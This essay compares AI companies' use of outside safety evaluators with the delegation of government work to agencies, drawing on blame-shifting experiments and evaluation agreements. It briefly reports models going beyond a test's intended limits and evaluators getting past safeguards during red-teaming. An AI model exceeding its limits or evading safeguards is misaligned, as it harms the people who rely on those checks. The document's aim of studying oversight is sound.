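| A chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and B chose the fair division | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A chose the fair division | 0.19 | 0.15 |

For the same unfair result, delegation reduced A's punishment by about 70%. It also had a cost, because B might choose fairly and leave A with 5 points instead of 9. In the experiment 40% of the Bs who had to decide chose unfairly, which makes A's expected payoff from delegating

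*0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.*

An A who chose unfairly in person could expect 4.73 points, and one who chose fairly 4.80. Delegating was therefore the most profitable choice.

To test whether As delegated to avoid punishment, Bartling and Fischbacher ran the same game without punishment. In that version, 6 of 35 As (17%) delegated, compared with 20 of 36 (56%) when a C could punish them. This is better evidence of motive than an interview can provide, because the possibility of punishment was the only difference between the two games. The six who delegated without any threat of punishment may have wanted to avoid feeling greedy.

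When other students played the game ten times, the Cs kept punishing mainly B, and the As learned to delegate more often. The share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Delegating to a person reduced the blame on A more than delegating to chance did. In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. When it did, the Cs took 2.98 points from A on average, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair division directly.

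Bartling and Fischbacher explain most of these results by asking how much each player raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Let *p₀* be the probability that observers expect before anyone acts, and *p₁* the probability once A has delegated. If B then chooses unfairly, A's share of the responsibility is

*(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)*

and B bears the rest. If delegating did not raise the probability, A's share is zero. Suppose observers start by expecting unfairness 40% of the time. If they also think that B is 40% likely to choose unfairly, A bears no responsibility for delegating. If they think B is 85% likely to do so, A's share is 0.45 divided by 0.6, or 75%. This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of the players' intentions and 21% for one based on the outcome alone. It implies that a delegate with a reputation for fairness protects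 the person who delegates much better than an obvious stooge does.

In later experiments, Oexl (2013, *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*) let delegates choose only between two unfair outcomes. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure assigns all the responsibility to the person who delegated, because delegating made an unfair outcome certain. But participants punished that person less than someone who chose unfairly in person, and they punished the powerless delegate more. This extra punishment disappeared when the delegate could only start a random draw. People seem to blame whoever appears to make the last choice, even when that choice does not affect whether the outcome is fair.

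Delegating only the announcement of a decision can increase punishment. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how money had been divided. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision-maker, announced an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. Their result suggests that the protection Bartling and Fischbacher found depends on delegating the decision itself.

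### Blame after real reforms

Students in a laboratory know exactly who decided what, but newspaper readers seldom do. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, analysed more than 1,200 Norwegian newspaper articles about health care from before and after a hospital reform in 2002. In the reform, the central government took over public hospitals from the counties and put them under separate health enterprises with their own boards. After a delay, central authorities received substantially less blame for problems in health care. This is surprising because the state had just become the hospitals' owner. Journalists may have cared more about who ran a hospital than about who owned it.

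Delegation did less for Denmark's transport ministers. In a Danish-language study, *Forvaltningens organisering og mediernes placering af det politiske ansvar*, Mortensen examined 5,140 newspaper articles about the state railway company, DSB, from 1995 to 2007. In 1999 DSB became an independent public corporation with its own board, and the ministry paid it under a contract to run trains. Where journalists held anyone responsible for good or bad news, they named DSB as mainly responsible about 64% of the time and the minister about 6%. The minister's share was already low before the reform, at 5.5%, and was 6.6% afterwards, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

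Delegation also reduced ministers' credit more than their blame. They were held mainly responsible in 7.1% of negative articles and 2.5% of positive ones. After 1999 their share of the blame tended to rise in periods with more bad news about DSB, so delegation protected them least when they most needed it. Mortensen suggests that the reform may have made DSB less loyal. In 2002 another company, Arriva, won the right to run trains in central Jutland, and DSB and the minister accused each other in the press. Evidence on whether agency status makes managers more willing to blame politicians was scarce for years, and Mortensen (2016) noted in *Agencification and Blame Shifting* that nobody had tested the question systematically.

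The Norwegian and Danish results may differ because the reforms were different. Norway changed who ran its hospitals, while Denmark gave a new legal form to a company that was already running the trains. Mortensen's working hypothesis is that only a fairly drastic reorganisation changes whom journalists blame. Both studies measure newspaper coverage, not whether anyone lost an election or a job.

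### The Prison Service, 1995

Britain's Prison Service became an agency in 1993, and at first the arrangement protected the minister. Three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, a high-security prison on the Isle of Wight, in January 1995. When a critical official report appeared that October, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the agency's chief executive, Derek Lewis, and kept his own job. Howard argued that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations.

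Lewis did not accept the blame and said that Howard had constantly interfered in operations. Lewis sued over his dismissal, obtained a settlement, and then published a memoir, *Hidden Agendas*. The dispute came to centre on whether Howard had threatened to overrule him about removing Parkhurst's governor. In May 1997, while Howard was standing for the leadership of the Conservative Party, the BBC interviewer Jeremy Paxman asked him about this roughly a dozen times and never got a direct answer. Howard had formally delegated the running of prisons, but he was still blamed because people suspected that he had gone on making decisions.

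### Which findings apply outside government

Ministers started the reforms in Britain and New Zealand and could reverse them, and most civil servants thought it was their duty to go along. The chief executive of a private company has no minister, so the main obstacle to bureau-shaping in government may be missing there. Personal preferences would then matter more, and Marsh et al. and Shaw found that these differ from person to person. An executive who enjoys running tests may well keep them in-house.

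The burden of supervision is more general, since anyone who delegates important work has to check that it is done properly. The laboratory results should also apply outside government, because the participants were not officials and did not answer to ministers or voters. But the delegates in Zurich made the final choice, whereas an AI developer that hires an outside evaluator normally keeps the release decision, so its executives are less able to shift blame than player A was. Their position also differs somewhat from that of Garofalo and Rott's decision-makers, because an evaluator produces evidence as well as delivering a message.

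Delegates' freedom to contest blame probably matters as much in companies as in government. Lewis could sue and write a memoir, and DSB could argue with its minister in the newspapers. An evaluator that needs the developer's written approval to publish has fewer ways to shift blame back to the developer.

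## How far does an AI company resemble a government department?

An AI company has rough equivalents of the three things that bureau-shaping involves in government: a senior official with some freedom to reorganise, a politician who can overrule that official, and work that divides into policy and delivery.

| In government | In an AI company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | Chief executive or head of safety | Often owns shares in the organisation |
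| Minister and parliament | Board, investors and regulators | Investors expect a return |
| Framework document | Evaluation agreement | Controls access, and sets no performance targets |
| Policy | Setting danger thresholds and making release decisions | The company can change its own thresholds |
| Delivery | Running the tests | The tests examine the company's own product |
| Executive agency | Outside evaluator | Belongs to a separate organisation |

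It is not obvious who in an AI company corresponds to the senior official. If it is the head of safety, then the chief executive is more like a minister, and ministers rather than officials drove the British reforms. Chief executives also led in 2026. Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators came in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to do the same. The heads of safety may have suggested the idea, but in public the process looked more like ministers announcing a reform than officials quietly arranging one. The theory probably fits only if the chief executives are treated as the officials, with the board above them.

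A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, much as a prime minister can dismiss a minister, and some boards have a committee that oversees safety. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that is about to assess OpenAI's safety tests, will give the committee its full findings and can complain to it directly. A parliamentary committee similarly oversees a government department, but its members answer to voters and usually question officials in public.

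The framework document and the evaluation agreement differ more than they appear to. James (2003) notes in *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall* that the chief executive of a Next Steps agency was free from daily interference, but that part of their pay, and in extreme cases their job, depended on performance. The department cared about results and left staffing and methods largely to the agency. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are nearly the reverse. OpenAI approves the staff, chooses the models and decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests during the six weeks. Transluce then has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. These terms make sense because OpenAI wants to protect its secrets, and setting a target for what an evaluator should find would defeat the purpose of hiring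 one.

The division between policy and delivery is also less clear in practice than in the table. The decision to release a model is plainly policy, and developers keep it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final version of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Designing a test is harder to classify. The AI Security Institute wants to attach a set of tests to each danger threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. Whoever writes those tests helps to define the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) includes in the work that outsiders may do a "holistic review" of the developer's reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion, which is close to advising on policy.

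Marsh and colleagues found a similar overlap in Whitehall. Permanent secretaries seldom worked on policy details, but they stepped in if a policy was politically sensitive, if it interested them personally, or if someone had blundered. An AI executive might likewise ignore hundreds of routine test results but look closely at the one that could delay a launch.

### No statute and no permanent contract

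The law requires much of what a government department does. A minister who moves pensions to an agency must still make sure pensioners are paid. General company law, under which AI companies are formed, neither requires them to test for biological weapons risk nor specifies who should do the testing. Their executives can therefore drop a task, which a minister usually cannot do without changing the law.

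The best reply is that the British agencies did not rest on statute either. James contrasts them with local councils and nationalised industries, which were separated from central government by law. An executive agency had only its framework document, and the minister could fold it back into the department. The split between policy and delivery that Dunleavy's followers wanted to explain was therefore an administrative choice, like those an AI company makes. But this reply does not address the duty to do the work. An official who hives off a dull service can assume that it will continue, whereas a dull test that a company executive hands over may disappear as soon as the outsider loses interest, unless a law or a public promise requires someone to run it.

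An AI company can also end its contract with an evaluator, though the evaluator has slightly more protection than a British agency did. A court can enforce a contract with a private body, whereas an agency's "contract" was an arrangement between two parts of the same government, and the minister made the final decision. But a court is little help if the agreement lasts six weeks, because the company can let it expire and not offer another.

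Ministers had practical reasons to keep an agency going, because abolishing it would leave them responsible for its staff and claimants. A developer that drops an evaluator has less to do than before, though its reputation may still suffer, especially if its chief executive has made a public promise. Two days after OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) included complaints that the scheme fell far short of what the company had promised. OpenAI drew this criticism for offering less access than people expected, even though it had not cancelled anything.

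### Shares and competitors

The officials Dunleavy describes would earn little more in a bigger department, but many AI executives own shares and can become much richer as their company grows. That prospect could easily outweigh a preference for interesting work.

Suppose a founder owns $500 million in shares and would give up $200,000 to stop managing safety tests. Outsourcing the tests would leave the founder worse off if it reduced the company's value by more than 0.04%. A head of safety who would also give up $200,000, but owns $5 million in shares, would accept a fall of up to 4%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that bureau-shaping is a better guide to the wishes of a head of safety than to those of a founder. This limits the theory's usefulness here, because the founder usually has more power to act on those wishes.

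Executives who own shares gain when the company as a whole grows, and the safety department is only a small part of it. Unlike Niskanen's official, a shareholder gains nothing from employing 200 testers if 50 would do, so shares do not give executives a reason to build a large testing department. Shares do give them a reason to dislike delay, because a thorough evaluation that holds back a profitable model for a month costs shareholders money. A civil servant whose agency pays benefits a month late loses little personally beyond some embarrassment.

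Unlike government departments, AI developers also compete for customers, investors and researchers, so a company whose executives arrange the work to suit themselves may fall behind. Gordon Tullock, an economist who reviewed Dunleavy's book, thought even government officials had less freedom than its model implied. Marsh and colleagues quote Tullock's warning that outside pressure can stop bureau-shaping as readily as it stops budget growth.

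However, competition only discourages choices that put a company at a disadvantage. If an outsider can run a routine test about as well and as cheaply as the company's own staff, rivals gain nothing when executives outsource it because they dislike routine work. Competition can also spread a practice that few executives would have chosen. Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's, so both companies bringing in evaluators in the same autumn is weak evidence that their executives wanted the same kind of work.

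The market also gives some evaluators leverage that agency chiefs lacked. A British agency belonged to one department, whereas METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work to a high standard. If METR lost one developer's cooperation, it could probably carry on, and the developer might struggle to find an equally respected replacement.

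### Checking the body that appointed you

The most serious difficulty with the comparison is that an evaluator examines the company that appointed it, whereas a benefits agency pays claimants on behalf of a ministry. The ministry wants the agency to do its job well, because mistakes embarrass the minister. An evaluator that does its job well may find a danger that the company has missed or played down, and the company then has to choose between an expensive delay and a release with a warning on file.

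Part of Dunleavy's explanation of why officials hive off work fits AI executives less well. When an official leaves a competent agency alone, the agency gains freedom and the official gains time for policy. An executive who leaves an evaluator alone also saves time, but runs a greater risk of an unwelcome finding. An executive who merely found the tests boring would leave the evaluator alone, but one who was worried about the results would not, however boring the tests were.

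Audit and inspection are closer parallels. In Britain the National Audit Office examines the accounts of government departments, and the House of Commons approves the appointment of its head. If a department could choose its own auditor, decide which accounts the auditor saw and read the report before anyone else, most people would regard that auditor as a consultant. Dunleavy did not set out to explain why an organisation would invite an inspector in, and government departments are usually inspected because somebody else insists on it. As Mowshowitz points out, nobody forced OpenAI to begin its embedded assessments, so they need another explanation.

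The best argument for the comparison is that many outside tests are not inspections. Developers sometimes hire outsiders only because they need extra staff or a specialist. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of the four groups in OpenAI's pilot. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Dunleavy's account of contracting out fits this kind of arrangement well.

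Some evaluators both inspect AI companies and provide services to them. The AI Security Institute describes its role as verifying companies' claims and being a "constructive partner" to them. Its staff provide a service when they find a way round a safeguard and help the developer repair it, but they act as inspectors if they tell the public that the developer's claim about the safeguard was wrong. The bureau-shaping model can therefore apply to some of an evaluator's tasks and not to others, even within one agreement.

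### Other reasons to bring in an evaluator

Blame avoidance explains why a nervous executive might want a well-known evaluator. After an accident, the company could point out that a respected outsider had tested the model. In the Zurich experiment, too, delegating protected people from blame best when observers expected the delegate to be fair. But a company that releases a model after a public warning is in a worse position than one that never asked for an opinion. An executive who mainly fears blame therefore wants a well-known evaluator, but also wants to choose the questions and be able to withhold the answers.

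Signalling is an economic explanation for why developers invite outside evaluators. A signal is an action that shows other people something they cannot observe directly, and it works because a bluffer would lose more by taking it than an honest person would. Customers and governments cannot easily see how safe a model is, so a careful developer could try to distinguish itself from a careless one by letting an outsider look. Developers are under growing pressure from regulators, companies and researchers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), and OpenAI lists building trust among its aims in inviting outside testers.

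Whether this works depends on how many bad findings reach the public. A developer gains from hiring an evaluator if

*q × r × L < G*

where *q* is the chance that the evaluator finds something bad, *r* is the share of bad findings that the evaluator can publish, *L* is what a published bad finding costs the developer, and *G* is the value of the trust it earns by allowing the evaluation. Suppose *L* is 40 points and *G* is 10. A careful developer has a 10% chance of a bad finding and a careless one has a 50% chance. If the evaluator can publish everything, the expected cost is 4 points for the careful developer and 20 for the careless one. Only the careful developer hires an evaluator, and customers can learn something from that.

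Now suppose that a developer can block four out of five bad findings. The expected loss falls to 0.8 points for the careful developer and 4 for the careless one, so both hire evaluators, and no one can infer how safe a company is from whether it has hired one. With these numbers, hiring an evaluator stops being a signal of safety once developers can block more than half of the bad findings.

Customers who knew that a developer could block an evaluator's findings would stop rewarding companies for hiring evaluators. But if customers don't know, the developer can keep that power and still collect the full 10 points. A developer that wants to signal safety will therefore give up control where its audience can check, and has no reason to give it up elsewhere. Outsiders can see fairly easily whether a report was published, but it is much harder for them to find out which internal records the evaluator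 requested and never received.

An evaluator's right to describe the conditions of its evaluation is valuable because disclosing them lets readers judge how much the evaluation is worth, although it also makes the evaluation less impressive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

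A signal can also persuade one audience but not another. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An executive at a bank that already buys advice from Accenture may be reassured that Accenture has tested the model. A regulator is more likely to notice that the tester and the company being tested are business partners.

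A much simpler explanation for outsourcing is that developers lack certain skills. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may have neither the data nor the experts. A company might need a nuclear weapons specialist for only a few weeks before each release, and hiring one would not give it access to state secrets. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity group, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be independent and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. A company that wanted only their expertise would have little reason to require this, or to issue a press release when it hired them.

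Developers may also be preparing for the law. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a developer that starts early has time to find an auditor and learn what the auditor will ask for. Developers also have political promises to keep. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling that pledge. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access, made on 12 September. A company concerned mainly with its formal obligations might cite the pledge and leave out the stronger promise.

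Starting early might also help a developer influence the rules. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it noted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Legislators who write such standards may well begin by copying what companies already do. A developer could want this because it has found an arrangement that works, or because it prefers a mild rule to a strict one.

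### What each explanation predicts

On its own, bureau-shaping predicts that executives will outsource routine work that needs many people and keep a small senior team. They would let the evaluator decide how to run the tests, because close supervision would use up the time they had saved, but they would still set the thresholds for acceptable danger themselves because they enjoy that work. Dunleavy's list of preferences gives them little reason to censor a report, except to avoid an unpleasant public row.

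| Explanation | Tasks that leave the company | In-house testing | Scope and publication | After a failure, the company | Independence of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau-shaping | Routine tests that need many staff | Shrinks to a small senior team | Company sets the scope and cares little about publication | Treats the test as the evaluator's operational job | Free to run its tests, with no say over policy |
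| Blame avoidance | Tests for the dangers most likely to cause a scandal | Continues out of public view | Company controls both, as quietly as it can | Blames the evaluator | Well known but controlled |
| Signalling | Tests that customers and governments care about | Continues | Company gives up the control that its audience can see | Defends the evaluator and answers for the release | As much as the audience can verify |
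| Scarce expertise | Specialised or classified tests | Continues and may grow | Company sets the scope and has little need to publish | Looks for a technical fault or a better specialist | Enough to give honest advice |
| Legal preparation | Tests that a law requires or soon will | Continues, with better records | Both follow the law or the expected law | Argues that it met its obligations | The legal minimum |

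The prediction about in-house testing is the most useful for judging bureau-shaping because, under the other explanations, a company has no strong reason to shrink its own team. Staff numbers could be misleading, though, because if total testing doubles, an in-house team can grow while doing a smaller share of the work.

Routine tests also differ from the routine office work that British departments gave to agencies, because a program can run many of them. An executive who is bored by this work can automate it without hiring anyone, and if the in-house team shrinks for that reason, the change would not be evidence about outsourcing. Dunleavy allowed for something like this when he included changes in working practices among his five strategies. The work that still needs many people is often red teaming, which a specialist may enjoy. AI executives may therefore have less drudgery to hand over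 than the officials who ran Britain's benefits system did.

A company's response to a failure is the best evidence of whether its motive was blame avoidance or signalling. Before a failure, both motives lead a company to choose a respected evaluator and talk about it in public. Afterwards, an executive who hired the evaluator to avoid blame has a reason to blame it, while one who hired it to win trust has a reason to protect its reputation, because the company will want to cite the same evaluator when it releases its next model.

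Real statements may be harder to classify. Two outside testers reported incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's models went beyond a test's intended limits. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities, and also defended independent testing. Its remark about the setup could shift some of the blame to the testers, while its defence of outside testing is what one would expect from a company that wants to keep using it as a signal.

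Several of these motives can operate at once in the same company. The head of safety may want fewer routine tests to manage, the lawyers may be concerned about Illinois law, and the sales staff may want a famous evaluator's name to show customers. They could all support the same agreement but disagree about its terms. If the lawyers insist on a right to redact the report, the sales staff have a weaker signal to offer customers.

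### What the evaluators' leaders want

Dunleavy's assumptions may also fit the people who run evaluation groups. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, when a test of the finished model would come too late. It adds that other risks depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine through a controlled interface to the model. Less than two months later, Apollo had an agreement to place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

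Embedded evaluators work in a small team of experts, doing new work close to the people in charge, which is almost exactly what Dunleavy thought senior officials wanted. There is a separate reason to embed them, which is that a final test cannot observe what happened during training. But an evaluator who cared only about safety and one who cared mostly about interesting work would both find that argument attractive, and it would be hard to tell them apart.

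METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It plans to spend the money on what it calls ambitious projects, including studying how well models act on their own and tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development. This work is important, and it is also more interesting than running the same test on every new release. If executives and non-profit evaluators both prefer the novel work, large firms such as Accenture may end up with most of the repetitive checks. Niskanen's budget-maximising model explains the $71 million more easily than Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model does, although Dunleavy's official would also ask for money for a few hard projects.

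Closeness to power also gives evaluators something to lose. An evaluator that takes no fee may still worry about losing its access, which can matter more to a researcher than the fee. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and have not yet settled the details. Starting small is a sensible way to build trust, but it means Transluce may have to write its first report on OpenAI while it is still negotiating the fuller assessment.

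## Which parts of safety evaluation have the companies handed over, and which have they kept?

Bureau-shaping requires work to leave the organisation. A ministry that keeps its benefits office and hires a consultant to check the payments has shed no work and must also manage the consultant. An AI developer that runs its own tests and asks outsiders for a second opinion is in much the same position. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations of these September models in-house. The two are versions of one model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted users.

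An evaluation has roughly eight steps, and outsiders play a large part in some of them and almost no part in others.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Setting thresholds | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Building tests | Anthropic and outside specialists | OpenAI, while outside evaluators bring tests of their own |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test, with advice from OpenAI |
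| Running the tests | Mostly Anthropic | OpenAI, with outside evaluators alongside |
| Interpreting the results | Evaluators draw conclusions, and Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold | Evaluators draw conclusions, and OpenAI assigns the risk rating |
| Making the release decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Publishing | Anthropic, with a summary from METR in the system card | OpenAI, while some evaluators also publish their own reports |

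Google DeepMind seems to follow the same pattern. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which describes internal teams as testing both a model's abilities and its safeguards, and outsiders as supporting them. In the first version of its safety framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind promised only to explore how to involve independent third parties. When it let outside groups test Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early model, it left the safety training and filters in place, so the groups could not find out what the model would do without them.

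### Risks and thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree make a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three categories that the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI.

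These thresholds are company policy, so the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Legislators may have more influence over this step than evaluators do. Anthropic keeps a second framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet its duties under California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

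### Building the tests

Outsiders do some of the most inventive evaluation work. For its biological tests, Anthropic used two long virology exercises that it had developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and a virology exam with images that SecureBio wrote with the Center for AI Safety. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, contributed a test of RNA sequence design. Dyno had given this test to 57 specialists since 2018, so Anthropic could compare its model's results with theirs. Anthropic would have struggled to collect those human results in the weeks before a release.

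Anthropic's role in this step resembles that of Birmingham's council architects in the 1960s, who supervised contracts while private firms designed the housing. An executive who wanted to keep the interesting work would keep this step in-house. The most likely reason Anthropic uses outsiders is that few people can write a good test of this kind, and most of them work elsewhere.

Anthropic still decides which tests count, sets the score at which a result becomes notable, and can retire a test. It plans to drop a SecureBio exercise in which a model tries to design DNA that gets past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that the successful designs would work in real biology. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so Anthropic is not dropping the test after an alarming result. But when a developer drops an outside evaluator's test, the evaluator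 has to find another way to get its results into the system card.

Some tests can only come from inside the company. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. An outsider would have to read years of a developer's private messages to build this test.

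### Drawing out what a model can do

A model's score depends heavily on its harness, which includes its tools, its instructions and its means of keeping track of a long task. The score also depends on the budget of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model is allowed to process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator set too small a budget.

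OpenAI wants evaluators to say which of three claims their test supports, because each claim needs a different setup. To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should use the strongest harness a capable user would have. To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and to test safeguards, use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out. A comparison under equal conditions can understate how dangerous each model is, so a reader who mistakes it for a measurement of full ability may be falsely reassured.

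OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its programming tool. It shares records of the model's reasoning with evaluators who need them to detect deception. METR and Apollo Research have had these records since GPT-5.

A company's advice on how to test its models tends to raise their scores, and a high score on a dangerous ability is bad news for the developer, so the advice is less suspicious than it may look. AISI used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The advice is less useful for testing a model's intentions. OpenAI says the playbook does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend.

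### Running the tests

METR examines how far new models could automate AI research. It had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, along with a large file of Anthropic's own results (METR, 2026). Three weeks later, in September, it had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It also evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November (METR, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describe the two evaluators' work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released eight days after Mythos 5.2.

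| Evaluator and model | What it tested | Access | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automating AI research | Early version through a controlled interface, and some company information | Findings dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release | Unpaid |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Automating AI research | Controlled interface | 10 working days | Unpaid |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automating AI research | Controlled interface with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | 10 working days | Unpaid |
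| Trajectory Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking | Model with its safeguards on | About 74 hours | Contractor, fee not stated |
| 10a Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking | Model with its safeguards on | Over 6,700 prompts, hours not stated | Contractor, fee not stated |
| Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking | Automated attacks on the model with its safeguards on | Not stated | Listed with the contractors, fee not stated |
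| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological misuse and safeguards | Versions with all, some or none of the biological safeguards | 15 working days to the final report | OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, and some decline |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Breaking into a simulated company network | Hacking safeguards off | Results published two weeks after release | Publicly funded |

Contracted red-teaming is the closest equivalent here to the delivery work that British departments gave to agencies. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked Fable 5.1 on the same tasks they had used on two earlier Claude models. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests. The work is repetitive and recurs with each release.

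Anthropic still does its own red teaming. It runs an automated attacker, a model that imitates a human red teamer and can make up to 400 calls to the model under test, backing up and trying again when a safeguard blocks it. The contractors' work overlaps with this testing but does not replace it.

The proportions look similar at OpenAI. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on alignment and on whether humans can monitor the model take up about fifty pages, of which outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research fill about four. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, since an evaluator may publish its full results elsewhere, but a company that had handed over this work would be unlikely to write more than nine-tenths of the account.

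A developer can also take a task back. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 before release but that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after an incident and tightened its containment, though eWeek found no clear reason to treat the two models differently. Two months later, the system card for Mythos 5.2 included AISI's testing again. Anthropic could do without AISI for one release because it had in-house tests to rely on. A ministry could hardly take pensions away from an agency for two months and then return them, because pensioners would still need paying in the meantime.

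### What developers say outside testing is for

The three uses of outside assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's report differ in whether they can take any work away from the developer.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluation. An outsider might rerun selected tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from results to safety conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of the last. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage, and METR read drafts of the argument, including an unredacted one. Confirmation cannot replace in-house work because it depends on the developer having done an evaluation to check.

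Robustness means that an outside evaluator studies the same question as the developer but chooses its own methods, as SecureBio did with its biology tests. A developer could in principle stop its own tests and rely on the outsider's, but the Forum recommends against this because the developer's teams know its systems deeply.

The remaining use, supplementation, adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and is the only one meant to relieve the developer of work. The Forum intends it for specialised subjects and busy periods, so a company may use it for work it never did, such as Dyno's RNA test, or for a few weeks before a launch.

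Confirmation usually makes more work for the developer. The Forum says that to rerun a test properly, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The developer's staff have to prepare all this. Suppose a test takes them 40 days, and supporting an outsider who runs it takes 15. The developer saves 25 days if it stops running the test itself, but adds 15 days of work if it continues. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly continue, which an executive who mainly wanted less testing to manage would not choose to do.

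### Access, information and time

Outside evaluators could not take over much of the work under the conditions they usually get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often had limited access to the model, little information about it and only days to test it. They warn that these limits produce false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability the model has.

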